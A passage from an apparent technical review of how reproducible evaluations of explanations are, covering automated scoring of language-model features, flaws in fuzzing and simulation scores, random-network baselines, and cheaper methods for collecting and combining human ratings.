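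Belz and colleagues also count the experiment on document summaries as settled, because the models ranked the two systems in the same order as the original study and one of the two repeats. But the models' average ranks were 1.33 and 1.35, an even smaller gap than the near-tie in the other repeat, so it would be fairer to say that the models found no difference.

The third experiment, on whether restyled sentences keep their meaning, was inconclusive. The models ranked 10 of the 15 pairs of systems in the same order as the original study did, and 9 in the same order as the repeat did.

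Belz and colleagues caution that a laboratory whose results disagree with the models may have done nothing wrong, since its raters may have been an unusual sample. They assume that if the models agree strongly with one another, the original study and one of the repeats, those results are more likely to be right than the one dissenting result. They base this on earlier work in which a range of models clearly agreed with one repeat in each of five disputed experiments.

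The weakness of this argument is that the models may share a bias. Developers train them on much of the same text and with similar methods, so their errors are probably correlated. If n judges are equally reliable and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, they are worth only this many independent judges:

effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If the correlation ρ between the models' errors is 0.8, two models count as 1.11 independent judges and 100 models as just under 1.25. Adding models cannot raise the number above 1/ρ, which is 1.25 here. Human raters can share a bias too, especially if they are colleagues, but agreement among models adds little evidence unless someone has measured how correlated their errors are.

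The case for using a model also depends on the question. Whether a scientific definition contains an error is a question of fact, and a good language model may answer it better than two raters with a search engine. In that case, the models' answers show which panel was right, but not which panel was typical. For a question like whether an explanation is complete or satisfying, the evaluation measures people's judgements, so a model's rating matters only if it predicts them.

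Belz and colleagues used the models only where human results conflicted. They could also run the models on experiments where three human panels agreed, such as the one on paraphrases. If the models ranked the systems differently from the panels, it would be hard to trust them to settle cases where people disagree.

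## Are scores computed without people more reproducible?

A language model can contain millions of features, far too many for people to describe and check, so researchers usually leave both jobs to other language models. Anyone with the same code, data and saved answers can recompute the resulting scores without recruiting raters. But recomputing a score doesn't show whether it would stay similar if an arbitrary setting changed, such as which passages the program picked, or whether it depends on the description at all.

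### How a language model scores a description

The method comes from *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2023). They showed GPT-4 passages that strongly activated a neuron in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, and asked for a short description of what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 then received only the description and predicted how strongly the neuron would activate on each word in a set of passages. The closer the predictions were to the real activations, the higher the score. The researchers released descriptions of all 307,200 neurons. The vast majority scored poorly, and just over 1,000 neurons had a description that scored at least 0.8.

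Most researchers now apply the method to features from a sparse autoencoder, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The autoencoder converts a model's internal activity into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and learns to rebuild the original activity from that list. Each position in the list is a feature.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a feature that activates in phrases like "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back". A language model described the feature as responding to words for directional movement or change, often "a return, reversal, or shift". Another model can score this description in three common ways.

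In simulation, the original method, the scorer predicts an activation for every word, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. Suppose the real activations on "were forced to retreat" are 0, 0, 0 and 8, and the scorer predicts 0, 3, 0 and 9. The correlation is 0.94. (In practice, researchers compute it over many passages at once.)

In detection, the scorer reads whole passages and decides which ones activate the feature. It should accept "were forced to retreat" and reject "frozen pizzas, snacks". In fuzzing, the scorer reads passages with some words marked and decides whether those words fit the description. It should accept the first passage if "retreat" is marked and reject the second if "pizzas" is.

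A scorer can do well at detection without knowing which word matters, and fuzzing can give a high score to a description that names the right words but the wrong contexts. Paulo and colleagues therefore suggest using both methods. They are also cheaper than simulation because the scorer only has to answer yes or no.

EleutherAI, the research group that developed these cheaper scores, estimated that interpreting 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300, or less than a tenth of a cent per feature, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. The experiments in which people predicted what activates a unit in an image model would have cost about $3.60 per unit.

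Even the best-scoring descriptions can be inaccurate. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) examined the top 0.6% of GPT-2's neurons by GPT-4's own scores. The neurons activated in 64% of the cases where their descriptions implied they would, and the descriptions covered only half of the cases in which the neurons activated. The study also found no evidence that the neurons played the causal role in the model that their descriptions suggested.

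### Changing choices that should not matter

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much the scores depend on the way researchers set up the evaluation. They aimed for about 250 features from each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, which is about 50 times larger. Besides simulation, detection and fuzzing, they used a score called purity, which checks whether the passages that activate a feature most strongly are the ones that express the described concept.

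They then changed one choice at a time. They took passages from the Pile (a broad mixture that was also the autoencoders' training data), C4 (web pages), Wikipedia or GitHub code. They made five random draws of ten passages from the 100 that activated each feature most. They had either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini write the descriptions. Finally, they compared each description with three paraphrases of it. Gemini Flash did all the scoring.

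To summarise the results, they used the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

ICC = (variance between features) / (variance between features + variance within a feature)

The variance within a feature is how much its score changes when the researchers change the set-up. If the variance between features is 0.03 and the variance within a feature is 0.01, the ICC is 0.75. An ICC of 1 means every feature keeps the same score across set-ups, and an ICC of 0 means features have no lasting differences, though estimates can fall slightly below 0. Unlike CV*, the ICC accounts for how much the features differ. Van der Ben and colleagues count an ICC of 0.75 or more as good and less than 0.5 as poor.

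The table gives the ICC for Pythia-160M first and Apertus-8B second.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the description | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |
| Model that wrote it | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Text collection | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Random draw of passages | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |

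Simulation scores hardly changed when the researchers reworded the description, which suggests that the scorer responded to the description's meaning. But when they drew different passages, a feature's score on one set did not predict its score on the next.

Researchers often use these scores to compare autoencoder designs, so van der Ben and colleagues also compared three designs and estimated how much of the variance came from the design. For simulation on Pythia-160M, they write that the random draw of passages accounted for 59% of the variance and the design for less than 7%, but their results table gives 50% and 2%. Either way, the choice of passages mattered far more than the design. The design mattered most for detection on Apertus-8B, where it accounted for 15% of the variance, according to the table.

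The highest-scoring design also depended on the model. The standard autoencoder had the highest average simulation score on Pythia-160M (0.76), but on Apertus-8B it came second to a newer design called Matryoshka (0.64 against 0.68). A paper that compares two designs using one sample from one text collection may therefore report a difference that would disappear with another sample.

### What the random draws did

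The draws affect the scores more oddly than random noise would. The table shows one Pythia feature's simulation scores in each of the five draws, along with the averages over all the features in both models.

| | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Draw 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature (algebra) | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.50 | −0.01 | −0.18 |
| Average, Pythia-160M | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.08 | −0.12 |
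| Average, Apertus-8B | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.09 | −0.13 |

The descriptions of the algebra feature were almost identical in all five draws, and its detection score was 0.65 every time. The passages must therefore have caused the changes in its simulation score.

The average score across 239 Pythia features ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 from draw to draw, and the averages for Apertus followed nearly the same pattern. If the program had picked passages independently for each feature, high and low scores would have largely cancelled out, and with a standard deviation of about 0.3, the Pythia average should have varied by only about 0.02. Each draw must therefore have raised or lowered the scores of many features together. One possible cause is that the program used the same random seed for every feature, and so picked the same positions from each list of 100 passages.

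The near-zero ICC does not prove that the ranking of features changed between draws, because a shift that affects all features equally lowers the ICC without changing their order. The lists of the ten highest-scoring features in each draw are better evidence. For simulation, the lists from different draws overlapped 0.82 times as much as random lists would on Pythia-160M and 0.97 times as much on Apertus-8B, so the top of the ranking was no more repeatable than expected by chance.

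A team can avoid drawing passages at random by always using the ten that activate a feature most, as van der Ben and colleagues did in their other comparisons. But which ten those are depends on the texts the team searched, and the ICC across text collections was also poor.

### Stable averages and unstable rankings

A stable average can hide large changes in the scores of individual features, as happened when the text collection was varied. On Pythia-160M, the average simulation score was similar with the Pile (0.71), C4 (0.67) and Wikipedia (0.66), and much lower only with code (0.57). But the ICC was 0.03, because individual features moved in both directions. If one feature rises from 0.4 to 0.9 and another falls from 0.9 to 0.4, the average stays the same and the ranking reverses.

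The ranking matters to researchers who select features to study by hand, or to steer a model by turning a feature up or down. If they choose the ten features with the highest scores, a different text collection could give them an almost entirely different ten. Rewording the descriptions had a much smaller effect. On Pythia-160M, about seven of the top ten features stayed the same after rewording for simulation, and nine for detection.

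However, results can differ between text collections because the texts themselves differ. A feature that responds to comments in computer code may be easy to describe from GitHub and hard to describe from Wikipedia, where it rarely activates. One Pythia feature was described as "diseases, infections, and medical conditions" based on Wikipedia, but its description based on GitHub was about computer viruses. Both descriptions may be right if the feature responds to infection in general, and its simulation scores were fairly high with all four collections (0.69 to 0.88).

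This explanation works less well for the Pile and C4, because both consist largely of general web text, yet their top ten features for simulation overlapped less than random lists would. Much of the variation between collections is therefore probably noise from the choice of passages.

An ICC can also be low because the features hardly differ, just as Krippendorff's α can be low when raters judge very similar items. Each detection score is based on about 20 passages, so one changed answer moves it by 0.05. In the random draws, the standard deviation between features was only about 0.05 to 0.06, so detection scores could have a poor ICC even though they moved very little.

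Fuzzing has a similar problem. The scorer's averages in the study were between 0.51 and 0.57, only slightly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that researchers should not rely on fuzzing alone. That is reasonable for their version of the test, but other versions give much higher scores, and the study doesn't show how stable those are.

They recommend repeating the evaluation with several random draws and reporting the ICC, the overlap between top features, or both. At EleutherAI's prices, ten repeats would cost about one cent per feature, so cost hardly justifies using only one draw. The study's conclusions are limited because it used one scorer and one layer of each model. A different scorer would probably have added variation.

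### High scores without reading the description

Repeating an evaluation cannot expose a flaw that is present every time. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found such a flaw in the fuzzing scores on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes features of language models with their descriptions. Chen examined 1,001 stored fuzzing runs for 500 random features of GPT-2 small. A typical run contains 20 passages that activate the feature and five that do not, all with some words marked.

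Chen wrote a rule that counts the marks in a passage and ignores the description and the text. It answers "no" if a passage has the number of marks that the program gives to non-activating passages, and "yes" otherwise. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of activating and non-activating passages that a scorer gets right, so always answering "yes" gives 0.5. The rule's balanced accuracy was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models whose answers Neuronpedia had stored.

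The rule works because the program that builds the test uses different methods to decide how many words to mark in activating and non-activating passages. In an activating passage, it marks only words whose activation is at least 30% of the strongest activation. In a non-activating passage, it marks as many words as have any activation in the activating passages on average, rounded up.

Suppose the activations in "were forced to retreat" are 0, 2, 1 and 8. The cut-off is 2.4, so only "retreat" gets a mark. But three words have activations above zero, so if the other activating passages are similar, every non-activating passage gets three marks. In the stored runs, non-activating passages averaged 3.6 marks and activating ones averaged 1.9.

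The comparison is slightly unfair to the language models, because Chen built the number of marks in non-activating passages into the rule. Another version used only the passages in the run, answering "yes" whenever a passage had fewer marks than the maximum, and scored 0.905. Chen devised this version after seeing the data, but then tested it on 500 new features under a plan fixed in advance, and it scored 0.902 against the language models' 0.844. For Gemma, another language model, there were only 27 stored runs, too few to show whether this version did better than the scorers.

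The language models probably did not use this pattern, although they could have. The two main scorers, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B, were no less likely to accept an activating passage when it had the number of marks typical of a non-activating one. Chen also removed the flaw by giving each non-activating passage the same pattern of marks as an activating one. The counting rule then fell to 0.499, which is chance, while Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy changed by only 0.001.

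So the flaw did not inflate Llama's score, but it makes the score hard to interpret, because a reader cannot tell from 0.838 whether the scorer used the description's meaning or counted marks.

Simulation also has shortcuts that don't require reading the descriptions. Neuronpedia cuts its GPT-2 passages so that the strongest activation is nearly always in the middle. On one set of features, a rule that predicts activation only on the middle word reached a correlation of 0.72, while a small Llama model that read the descriptions reached 0.39. In the data OpenAI released in 2023, each neuron's five most activating passages come first in the file. For 400 neurons, predicting activation throughout those five passages and nowhere else gave an average correlation of 0.227, compared with GPT-4's 0.160. GPT-4 didn't see the order of the file, so it could not have used this shortcut, but the comparison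 shows that its score was modest.

Chen recommends cutting passages at random positions, matching the marks, and reporting every score alongside that of the best rule that ignores the description. Another check is to give the scorer the description of a different feature. Chen did this with Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers, on passages cut at random positions. Jev's average correlation was 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with the wrong ones, so it was clearly using the descriptions. This check can reveal even shortcuts that nobody has thought of, because a scorer that relies on one would keep a high score with the wrong description.

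### Are the published rankings wrong?

Chen's conclusion is about how high the scores are. A fuzzing score of 0.84 is weak evidence for a description if counting marks gives 0.97. But the better of two descriptions or autoencoders may still get the higher score.

To test whether the shortcuts change rankings, Chen compared Jev's simulation scores for 49 features on Neuronpedia's passages and on passages cut at random positions. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.732, and the planned test did not show that the shortcuts had changed the order. This is only weak evidence that the order is unaffected, because we don't know whether the test would detect a real change. When Chen added a similar cue to some passages to check, the scores rose but the ranking hardly moved.

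Chen also examined a published comparison of two autoencoders for a Gemma model, in which the one with more features scored 0.03 higher at fuzzing. The counting rule did slightly better on the smaller autoencoder, so the shortcut cannot explain why the larger one scored higher. When Llama 3.1 70B did the scoring, matching the marks changed the gap between the two autoencoders by only 0.004.

However, with Llama, the smaller autoencoder was ahead by about 0.02 to 0.03, which was not statistically significant. The published ranking may therefore be fragile for reasons unrelated to the marks. The random draws are another reason to doubt such small differences.

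These attempts also show that automated scores can be hard to recompute. Neuronpedia stored the scorers' answers, so anyone can recount them. But when Chen ran Llama 3.1 70B again on the original items, its accuracy was 0.861 instead of the stored 0.812. Chen's run used different software, and the model's answers also involve some randomness. Chen could not run Gemini 2.0 Flash because its provider had shut it down in June 2026. A team that relies on a commercial model can therefore lose all access to its scorer, just as a live study loses access to its raters.

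### Features of networks that have learned nothing

Researchers usually hope that a well-described feature reflects something the model has learned, but a high score may not show this, even when the scorer reads the description and the description is accurate. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training sparse autoencoders on networks with random weights, which cannot predict text at all.

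One study compared Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with randomized versions of the same models. Llama 3.1 70B described 100 features from every autoencoder trained on these networks and scored the descriptions by fuzzing. The scores for the trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model, but the random networks scored lower in the smaller models.

As a control, the researchers fed a trained network new random numbers for every word, so the same word never had the same input twice. The network's features scored close to chance. Fuzzing can therefore identify features that have no pattern, but it often cannot distinguish a random network from a trained one.

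This is probably because a random network still processes the same word consistently, which lets an autoencoder find features for single words. One feature from an untrained network activated on the word "papers", and the language model's description correctly mentioned that word in connection with academic and legal documents. A description like that deserves a high score, but it would be a mistake to conclude from it that the network had learned about documents.

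Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activations were spread over different words. In trained networks the spread grew in later layers, as we would expect if the features there are more abstract, while in random networks it stayed lower. Only the trained networks had features that responded to many different words and still got high scores.

The researchers recommend that anyone who reports these scores also report them for a random version of the same network, and add a measure of how abstract the features are. They do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones.

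## How can live human ratings be made cheaper and more repeatable?

Having three people check every image in a 50,000-image dataset for the concept that one neuron supposedly detects would cost about $600. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), Oikarinen and colleagues got an approximate result for $2.16 by choosing which images to show and combining the raters' answers more carefully. The paper is the final version of a crowdsourcing study first released in 2025, and several figures have changed. For example, they now estimate that workers answer wrongly about 23% of the time, not 13%.

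### Why the most activating images are not enough

Researchers often show raters only the images that activate a neuron most strongly and ask whether the description fits. Bau and colleagues tested their neuron labels in roughly this way. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows that such a test measures only recall, here the share of activating images that contain the described concept.

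They give the example of a neuron that responds to pets and a dataset of six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron activates only on the dogs and the cat. In the table, precision is the share of images containing the concept that activate the neuron.

| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
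| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Raters who see only the dogs and the cat will accept "animal" as readily as "pet", because they never see the bear that leaves the neuron inactive. Precision has the opposite weakness, since "dog" gets a perfect score even though it leaves out the cat. Only IoU scores "pet", the correct description, above both "animal" and "dog".

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng turned this example into two tests for any scoring measure. In the missing labels test, they delete a correct concept's label from a random half of the images that have it, which imitates a description that is too narrow. In the extra labels test, they add the label to random other images until twice as many have it, which imitates a description that is too broad. A sound measure should score the altered labels lower than the correct ones.

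Five of the 18 measures passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, F1 (which combines precision and recall) and AUPRC (which combines them across all cut-offs). Adding labels never lowered recall.

Correlation passed only when the researchers computed it on a random sample of inputs. Some automated evaluations of language models instead use half strongly activating passages and half random ones. With that mixture, adding labels lowered the correlation for only 60% of real neurons, compared with 99.9% for a random sample. The researchers think this explains why some of OpenAI's highest-scoring descriptions of GPT-2 neurons did badly in a later test.

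The measures mostly fail on rare concepts. If 10 images in 10,000 show a concept, doubling the labels adds only ten more, and a measure that depends mainly on the other 9,980 images will hardly change. Many neurons and most sparse autoencoder features activate rarely, so this is common.

Passing both tests is a minimum requirement, so the researchers also checked how well each measure ranked correct descriptions above wrong ones for neurons whose function they knew, such as the output neuron for one class. Correlation did best, with 0.88 out of a possible 1, and recall scored 0.67.

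### Choosing which images to show

A study that uses correlation requires knowing which images in the whole dataset contain the concept, including images that don't activate the neuron. A small random sample rarely contains enough examples of the concept. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, 50 for each class. If the concept is one kind of lizard, more than four in five random samples of 180 images will contain no images of it.

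Oikarinen and colleagues use importance sampling, which shows raters the informative images more often and then corrects for having done so. The most informative images are those that contribute most to the correlation, where both the neuron's activation and the concept's presence are far from average. Nobody knows in advance where the concept is present, so SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, supplies a guess. The program then draws each image x with probability

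q(x) = 0.8 × q_SigLIP(x) + 0.2 × p(x)

where p(x) is the probability under plain random sampling, here 1/50,000. Each answer gets the weight p(x)/q(x), so images that the program picks more often count for less.

If half of SigLIP's share of the draws goes to the 50 lizard images, about 72 of the 180 images that raters see will show lizards, each with a weight of about 0.0025. The weighted share of lizards is then 72 × 0.0025/180, or 0.001, which is their true share in the dataset. Because 20% of the draws are random, no weight exceeds 5, so an image that SigLIP wrongly scores as irrelevant can still appear without dominating the result.

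This reduced the number of images needed for a given accuracy by a factor of about 13 (the 2025 version said 30). The saving depends on how well SigLIP recognises the concept. With 180 images, the average error in the correlation fell from 68% to 9% for neurons whose concept SigLIP detected almost perfectly, but only from 27.1% to 26.8% for neurons where SigLIP did little better than chance. A poor guess from SigLIP therefore saves little money, but the weights prevent it from biasing the result.

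### Combining noisy answers

The raters often disagreed. Oikarinen and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for chance much as Krippendorff's α does. Kappa was 0.27 for descriptions of neurons in ResNet-50 and 0.19 for those in a vision transformer. In a preliminary test, it was 0.77 when three of the researchers rated images and 0.40 for crowdworkers. Some of the disagreement came from the descriptions. One method sometimes produced "Undetermined Selectivity", and nobody can say which images match that phrase.

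Errors matter most when the concept is rare. If each rater is wrong 23% of the time, a majority vote of three is wrong 13% of the time. Applied to all 50,000 images, it would correctly find about 43 of the 50 lizards and also mark around 6,700 other images as lizards. (In reality, few people would mistake a lorry for a lizard, so the errors would be less evenly spread.)

Bayesian aggregation replaces the vote with a probability that the concept is present. It starts from a prior probability β and updates it with the answers. If k of m raters say yes and each has an error rate of η, the result is

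P = β(1 − η)ᵏηᵐ⁻ᵏ / [β(1 − η)ᵏηᵐ⁻ᵏ + (1 − β)ηᵏ(1 − η)ᵐ⁻ᵏ]

The table applies this to three raters. The two middle columns use the study's prior of 0.05 for every image, with the old and new estimates of the error rate. The last column is for an image with a SigLIP prior of 0.9.

| Raters who say yes | Majority vote | Prior 0.05, error 13% | Prior 0.05, error 23% | Prior 0.9, error 23% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
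| 0 | No | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| 1 | No | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.73 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.97 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.94 | 0.66 | 1.00 |

With the uniform prior, two yes votes out of three are weak evidence that a rare concept is present, because it is more likely that the concept is absent and two raters are wrong. The exact value of the prior made little difference to the correlation in the study's tests. A SigLIP prior has a much larger effect. In the last column, the image probably counts as a lizard even though two of the three raters said it was not one.

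Bayesian aggregation reduced the number of ratings per image by a factor of about 3 (5 in the 2025 version). Combined with importance sampling, which chooses the images to rate, it reduced the cost by a factor of about 40. Most of the saving comes from importance sampling. In a simulation, Bayesian aggregation alone needed 25 times as many ratings as the two techniques together, and random sampling with a majority vote needed 40 times as many.

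Each rating costs $0.004, because workers received $0.05 and the platform $0.01 for every 15 images. Collecting three ratings for each of 50,000 images would therefore cost $600 per description. A team that accepts a less precise answer can label only a sample of the images. The researchers estimate that random sampling with a majority vote would match their accuracy for about $90 per description, or $90,000 for the 1,000 descriptions in their study, whereas they paid $2,160. In the 2025 version, which had a third as many ratings, they estimated $108,000 for random sampling and paid $720.

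The factor of 40 is relative to the $90 baseline. The $2.16 and $600 figures are for different levels of precision, so comparing them directly would overstate the saving. In a preliminary test, the expected error in each correlation was about 20% with the SigLIP prior and 25% with the uniform one. These errors are small enough to compare averages over 100 neurons but too large to determine which of two descriptions is better for a single neuron. The study used Amazon Mechanical Turk, which has since closed, so a team that repeats it on another platform will have to measure the error rate again.

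### How five description methods compared

The main study covered 100 random neurons from a late layer of each model. Three people rated each of 180 images for every description. The five methods had scored well on an automated evaluation that used SigLIP to judge whether each image contained the concept.

Linear Explanations, limited here to one concept per neuron, chooses the concept that best predicts the neuron's activation over its whole range. CLIP-Dissect matches the neuron with concepts using CLIP, a model similar to SigLIP. INVERT chooses from ImageNet's labels. DnD and MAIA use language models to write the description. The table gives the average correlation between activation and concept.

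| Method | ResNet-50: automated | ResNet-50: people, uniform prior | ResNet-50: people, SigLIP prior | Transformer: automated | Transformer: people, uniform prior | Transformer: people, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.241 | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.297 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.185 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.187 | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.134 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
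| DnD | 0.153 | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.105 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.140 | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.150 | 0.056 | 0.126 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column, but the size of its lead depends on the prior. For the transformer, it beat CLIP-Dissect by 0.008 with the uniform prior and by 0.088 with the SigLIP prior. The SigLIP prior probably favours Linear Explanations, because the version in the study also used SigLIP to choose its concepts, and a related model then helps to decide whether those concepts are present. Using a newer version of SigLIP for the prior gave nearly the same results, but that does not remove the overlap.

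The choice of prior matters even more when deciding whether to trust the automated score. With the SigLIP prior, people's ratings put the five methods for the transformer in the same order as the automated score did. With the uniform prior, the last three methods appear in reverse order. Across both models, people's ratings matched the automated order for 19 of 20 pairs of methods with the SigLIP prior and 16 with the uniform prior. Part of the apparent agreement between people and the automated score therefore comes from using SigLIP in both the prior and the score.

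Many of the differences between methods are too small to support a ranking. On ResNet-50 with the uniform prior, CLIP-Dissect, DnD and INVERT are within 0.004 of one another, while each average has a standard error of 0.008 to 0.010. DnD stood out in the 2025 version because it rose from fourth in the automated ranking to second in the human one. It is now third, negligibly behind CLIP-Dissect.

Comparing the two versions roughly shows how repeatable the human results are, although some ratings may appear in both. With the uniform prior, 16 of the 20 pairs kept their order, about the same proportion as in the ReproHum repeats. Linear Explanations and CLIP-Dissect stayed first and second for the transformer, but MAIA fell from third to last and DnD rose from last to third. Nine of the ten averages fell, which fits the pattern of scores changing more than rankings. The researchers changed both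 the number of ratings and their assumptions about rater error, so people's answers are not the only possible cause of these differences.

The researchers report that Linear Explanations was significantly better than the other methods, except CLIP-Dissect with the uniform prior. Their p-values don't follow from the averages and standard errors they publish. For example, they give p = 0.008 for its lead over INVERT on ResNet-50 with the uniform prior, but an ordinary two-sample test on those figures gives about 0.03 (one-sided) or 0.06 (two-sided). Since every method described the same neurons, a test comparing them neuron by neuron would be more suitable.

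An experiment without raters also favoured Linear Explanations. The researchers used each description to find a neuron that could recognise a class the network had not learned, such as one in the CIFAR-10 image set. Neurons found with Linear Explanations classified best on all three datasets, although on one they beat those found with CLIP-Dissect by only 0.727 to 0.726. The poor results of DnD and MAIA may be out of date, because these methods used Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o from August 2024, and current language models would probably write better descriptions.

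People may not have been more accurate than SigLIP in this study. In the preliminary test, the researchers compared both with ImageNet's labels. SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 800 human ratings per neuron with the uniform prior, and the main study collected only 540. The hybrid of the two was most accurate with 100 to 1,000 ratings, and human ratings alone were most accurate above that. However, the test used ten neurons with fairly unambiguous ImageNet classes, which SigLIP recognises well. People may have a larger advantage on a concept like "vibrant green elements in nature".

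### Correcting automated scores with a few ratings

A SigLIP prior draws the result towards SigLIP's opinion, whether or not that opinion is right. Another way to combine people and a program is to use the human ratings to measure the program's average error and then subtract it. Statisticians call one version of this control variates, and Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed another that gives valid confidence intervals however bad the program is. *PERRY* (2025) states the basic estimate for an average as

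corrected average = (average automated score on all N items) + (average of human rating minus automated score on the n rated items)

Suppose a program scores 1,000 explanations and averages 3.7 out of 5. People rate 100 of them and average 3.4, while the program averages 3.9 on the same 100. The program scores 0.5 too high on average, so the corrected average for all 1,000 is 3.7 − 0.5, or 3.2. This is lower than the human average because the 100 explanations were better than typical, judging by the program's scores.

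If the automated scores are mostly noise, this correction can make the estimate worse. The control variates method therefore multiplies the automated scores by a coefficient α, which equals the covariance between human and automated scores divided by the variance of the automated scores. If human and automated scores are unrelated, α is close to zero and the estimate is close to the human average. *PPI++* (2023) adds a similar automatic adjustment to prediction-powered inference.

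Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, give a formula for how many human ratings a team can save by combining them with automated scores. If automated scores are unlimited and their correlation with individual human ratings is r, the team needs only 1 − r² times as many ratings as it otherwise would. The automated scores must cover many more items than people rate. If they cover only the same items, the correction from the automated scores is zero and saves no ratings.

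Published correlations often compare a program with the average of several raters, which makes the saving look too large. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, include the noise of individual raters. If r is the correlation with the average of very many raters, and γ is the variance between raters divided by the variance between items, then

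share of ratings needed = (1 − r² + γ)/(1 + γ)

| Correlation r | Needed if r is with individual ratings | Needed if r is with the average of many raters and γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | 82% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 88% |
| 0.8 | 36% | 68% |
| 1 | 0% | 50% |

The first row is close to the correlation between human-attention masks and the cat and dog ratings. Each of those ratings was an average over about 20 people, so using the masks this way would save less than 18%. Even a program that perfectly predicted the average rating would save only half when γ is 1, because the team would still need to average out the noise in the ratings it collects. In Chaganty and colleagues' data on summaries and answers to questions, γ ranged from 0.36 to 1.23.

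The savings in practice have been modest. Chaganty and colleagues saved 7% to 13% with metrics such as ROUGE. In comparisons of chatbots, Zhou and colleagues saved up to 12.2% with existing models as judges and up to 24.8% with a judge trained on earlier human preferences.

Newer models do not necessarily help much more. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people's preferences between chatbot answers 68% of the time. If both answers win equally often, that is a correlation of about 0.37, which would save 13%. A better model may not save much more, because people disagree with each other about which answer is better.

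These applications cover summaries, question answering and chatbots, not explanations. *RouterInterp* (2026) comes close to applying the method to explanations. It describes which texts activate different "experts", the parts of a language model that handle different inputs, and uses another language model to judge the descriptions. Two people and the judging model labelled the same 150 examples, and the model agreed with the people about as well as they agreed with each other. The researchers took this as support for using the model's scores alone. They could also have used the 150 labels to correct the model's average score, which would have protected the result against errors that the comparison was too small to detect.

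The same approach would work for PASTA, the model trained to predict people's ratings of explanations. If a team had people rate 100 of a new method's heatmaps, it could remove PASTA's average error on that method. With a correlation of 0.50, this would save at most 25%, and each new method would need its own correction. But the average would be right even if PASTA's predictions for the method were far off. A team that wants to check an automated ranking against people should prefer this kind of correction, or a uniform prior, to a prior from the scorer.

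### Clearer questions

Reducing the noise in each rating helps whether or not a program is involved. When Chaganty and colleagues asked workers to rate the overall quality of summaries from 1 to 3, γ was 1.00. When workers instead edited each summary to improve it, and the score was the amount of editing, γ fell to 0.36. The editing task needs about 32% fewer judgements for the same precision relative to the differences between summaries, but each judgement cost $0.40 instead of $0.15, so the total cost would be about 80% higher. The amount of editing is also a different measure of quality, and may not be the one a team wants.

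Other changes were cheaper. Workers gave noisier ratings on a five-point scale than on a three-point one. When workers rated answers to questions, asking them to highlight the text that supported their judgement improved the results at no extra cost. Every worker also had to complete an interactive tutorial, which took about five minutes and paid $0.75.

Attention checks did not work for summary ratings, because people could reasonably disagree about the check items too. Requiring edits discouraged careless work more effectively. Someone rating a written explanation could similarly mark the sentence that makes it incomplete, which would also show whether two raters understood "complete" the same way.

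### Shared tools and planning

Researchers who design every study from scratch introduce differences unrelated to the explanations. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022) released *HIVE*, a set of tasks and interfaces for testing visual explanations, and used it to compare four methods with nearly 1,000 participants. In one task, participants see explanations for several possible labels and choose the label they think is correct. This tests whether explanations help people tell right predictions from wrong ones. Participants tended to find explanations convincing even when the prediction was wrong.

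*OpenHEXAI* (Ma, Lai and colleagues, 2024) does something similar for studies in which people make decisions with a model's help. It supplies datasets, trained models, explanation methods, a web application, and tools for estimating how much a study will cost and how many participants it needs.

That second estimate is called a power analysis. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about

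n = 2 × (2.8 × s/d)²

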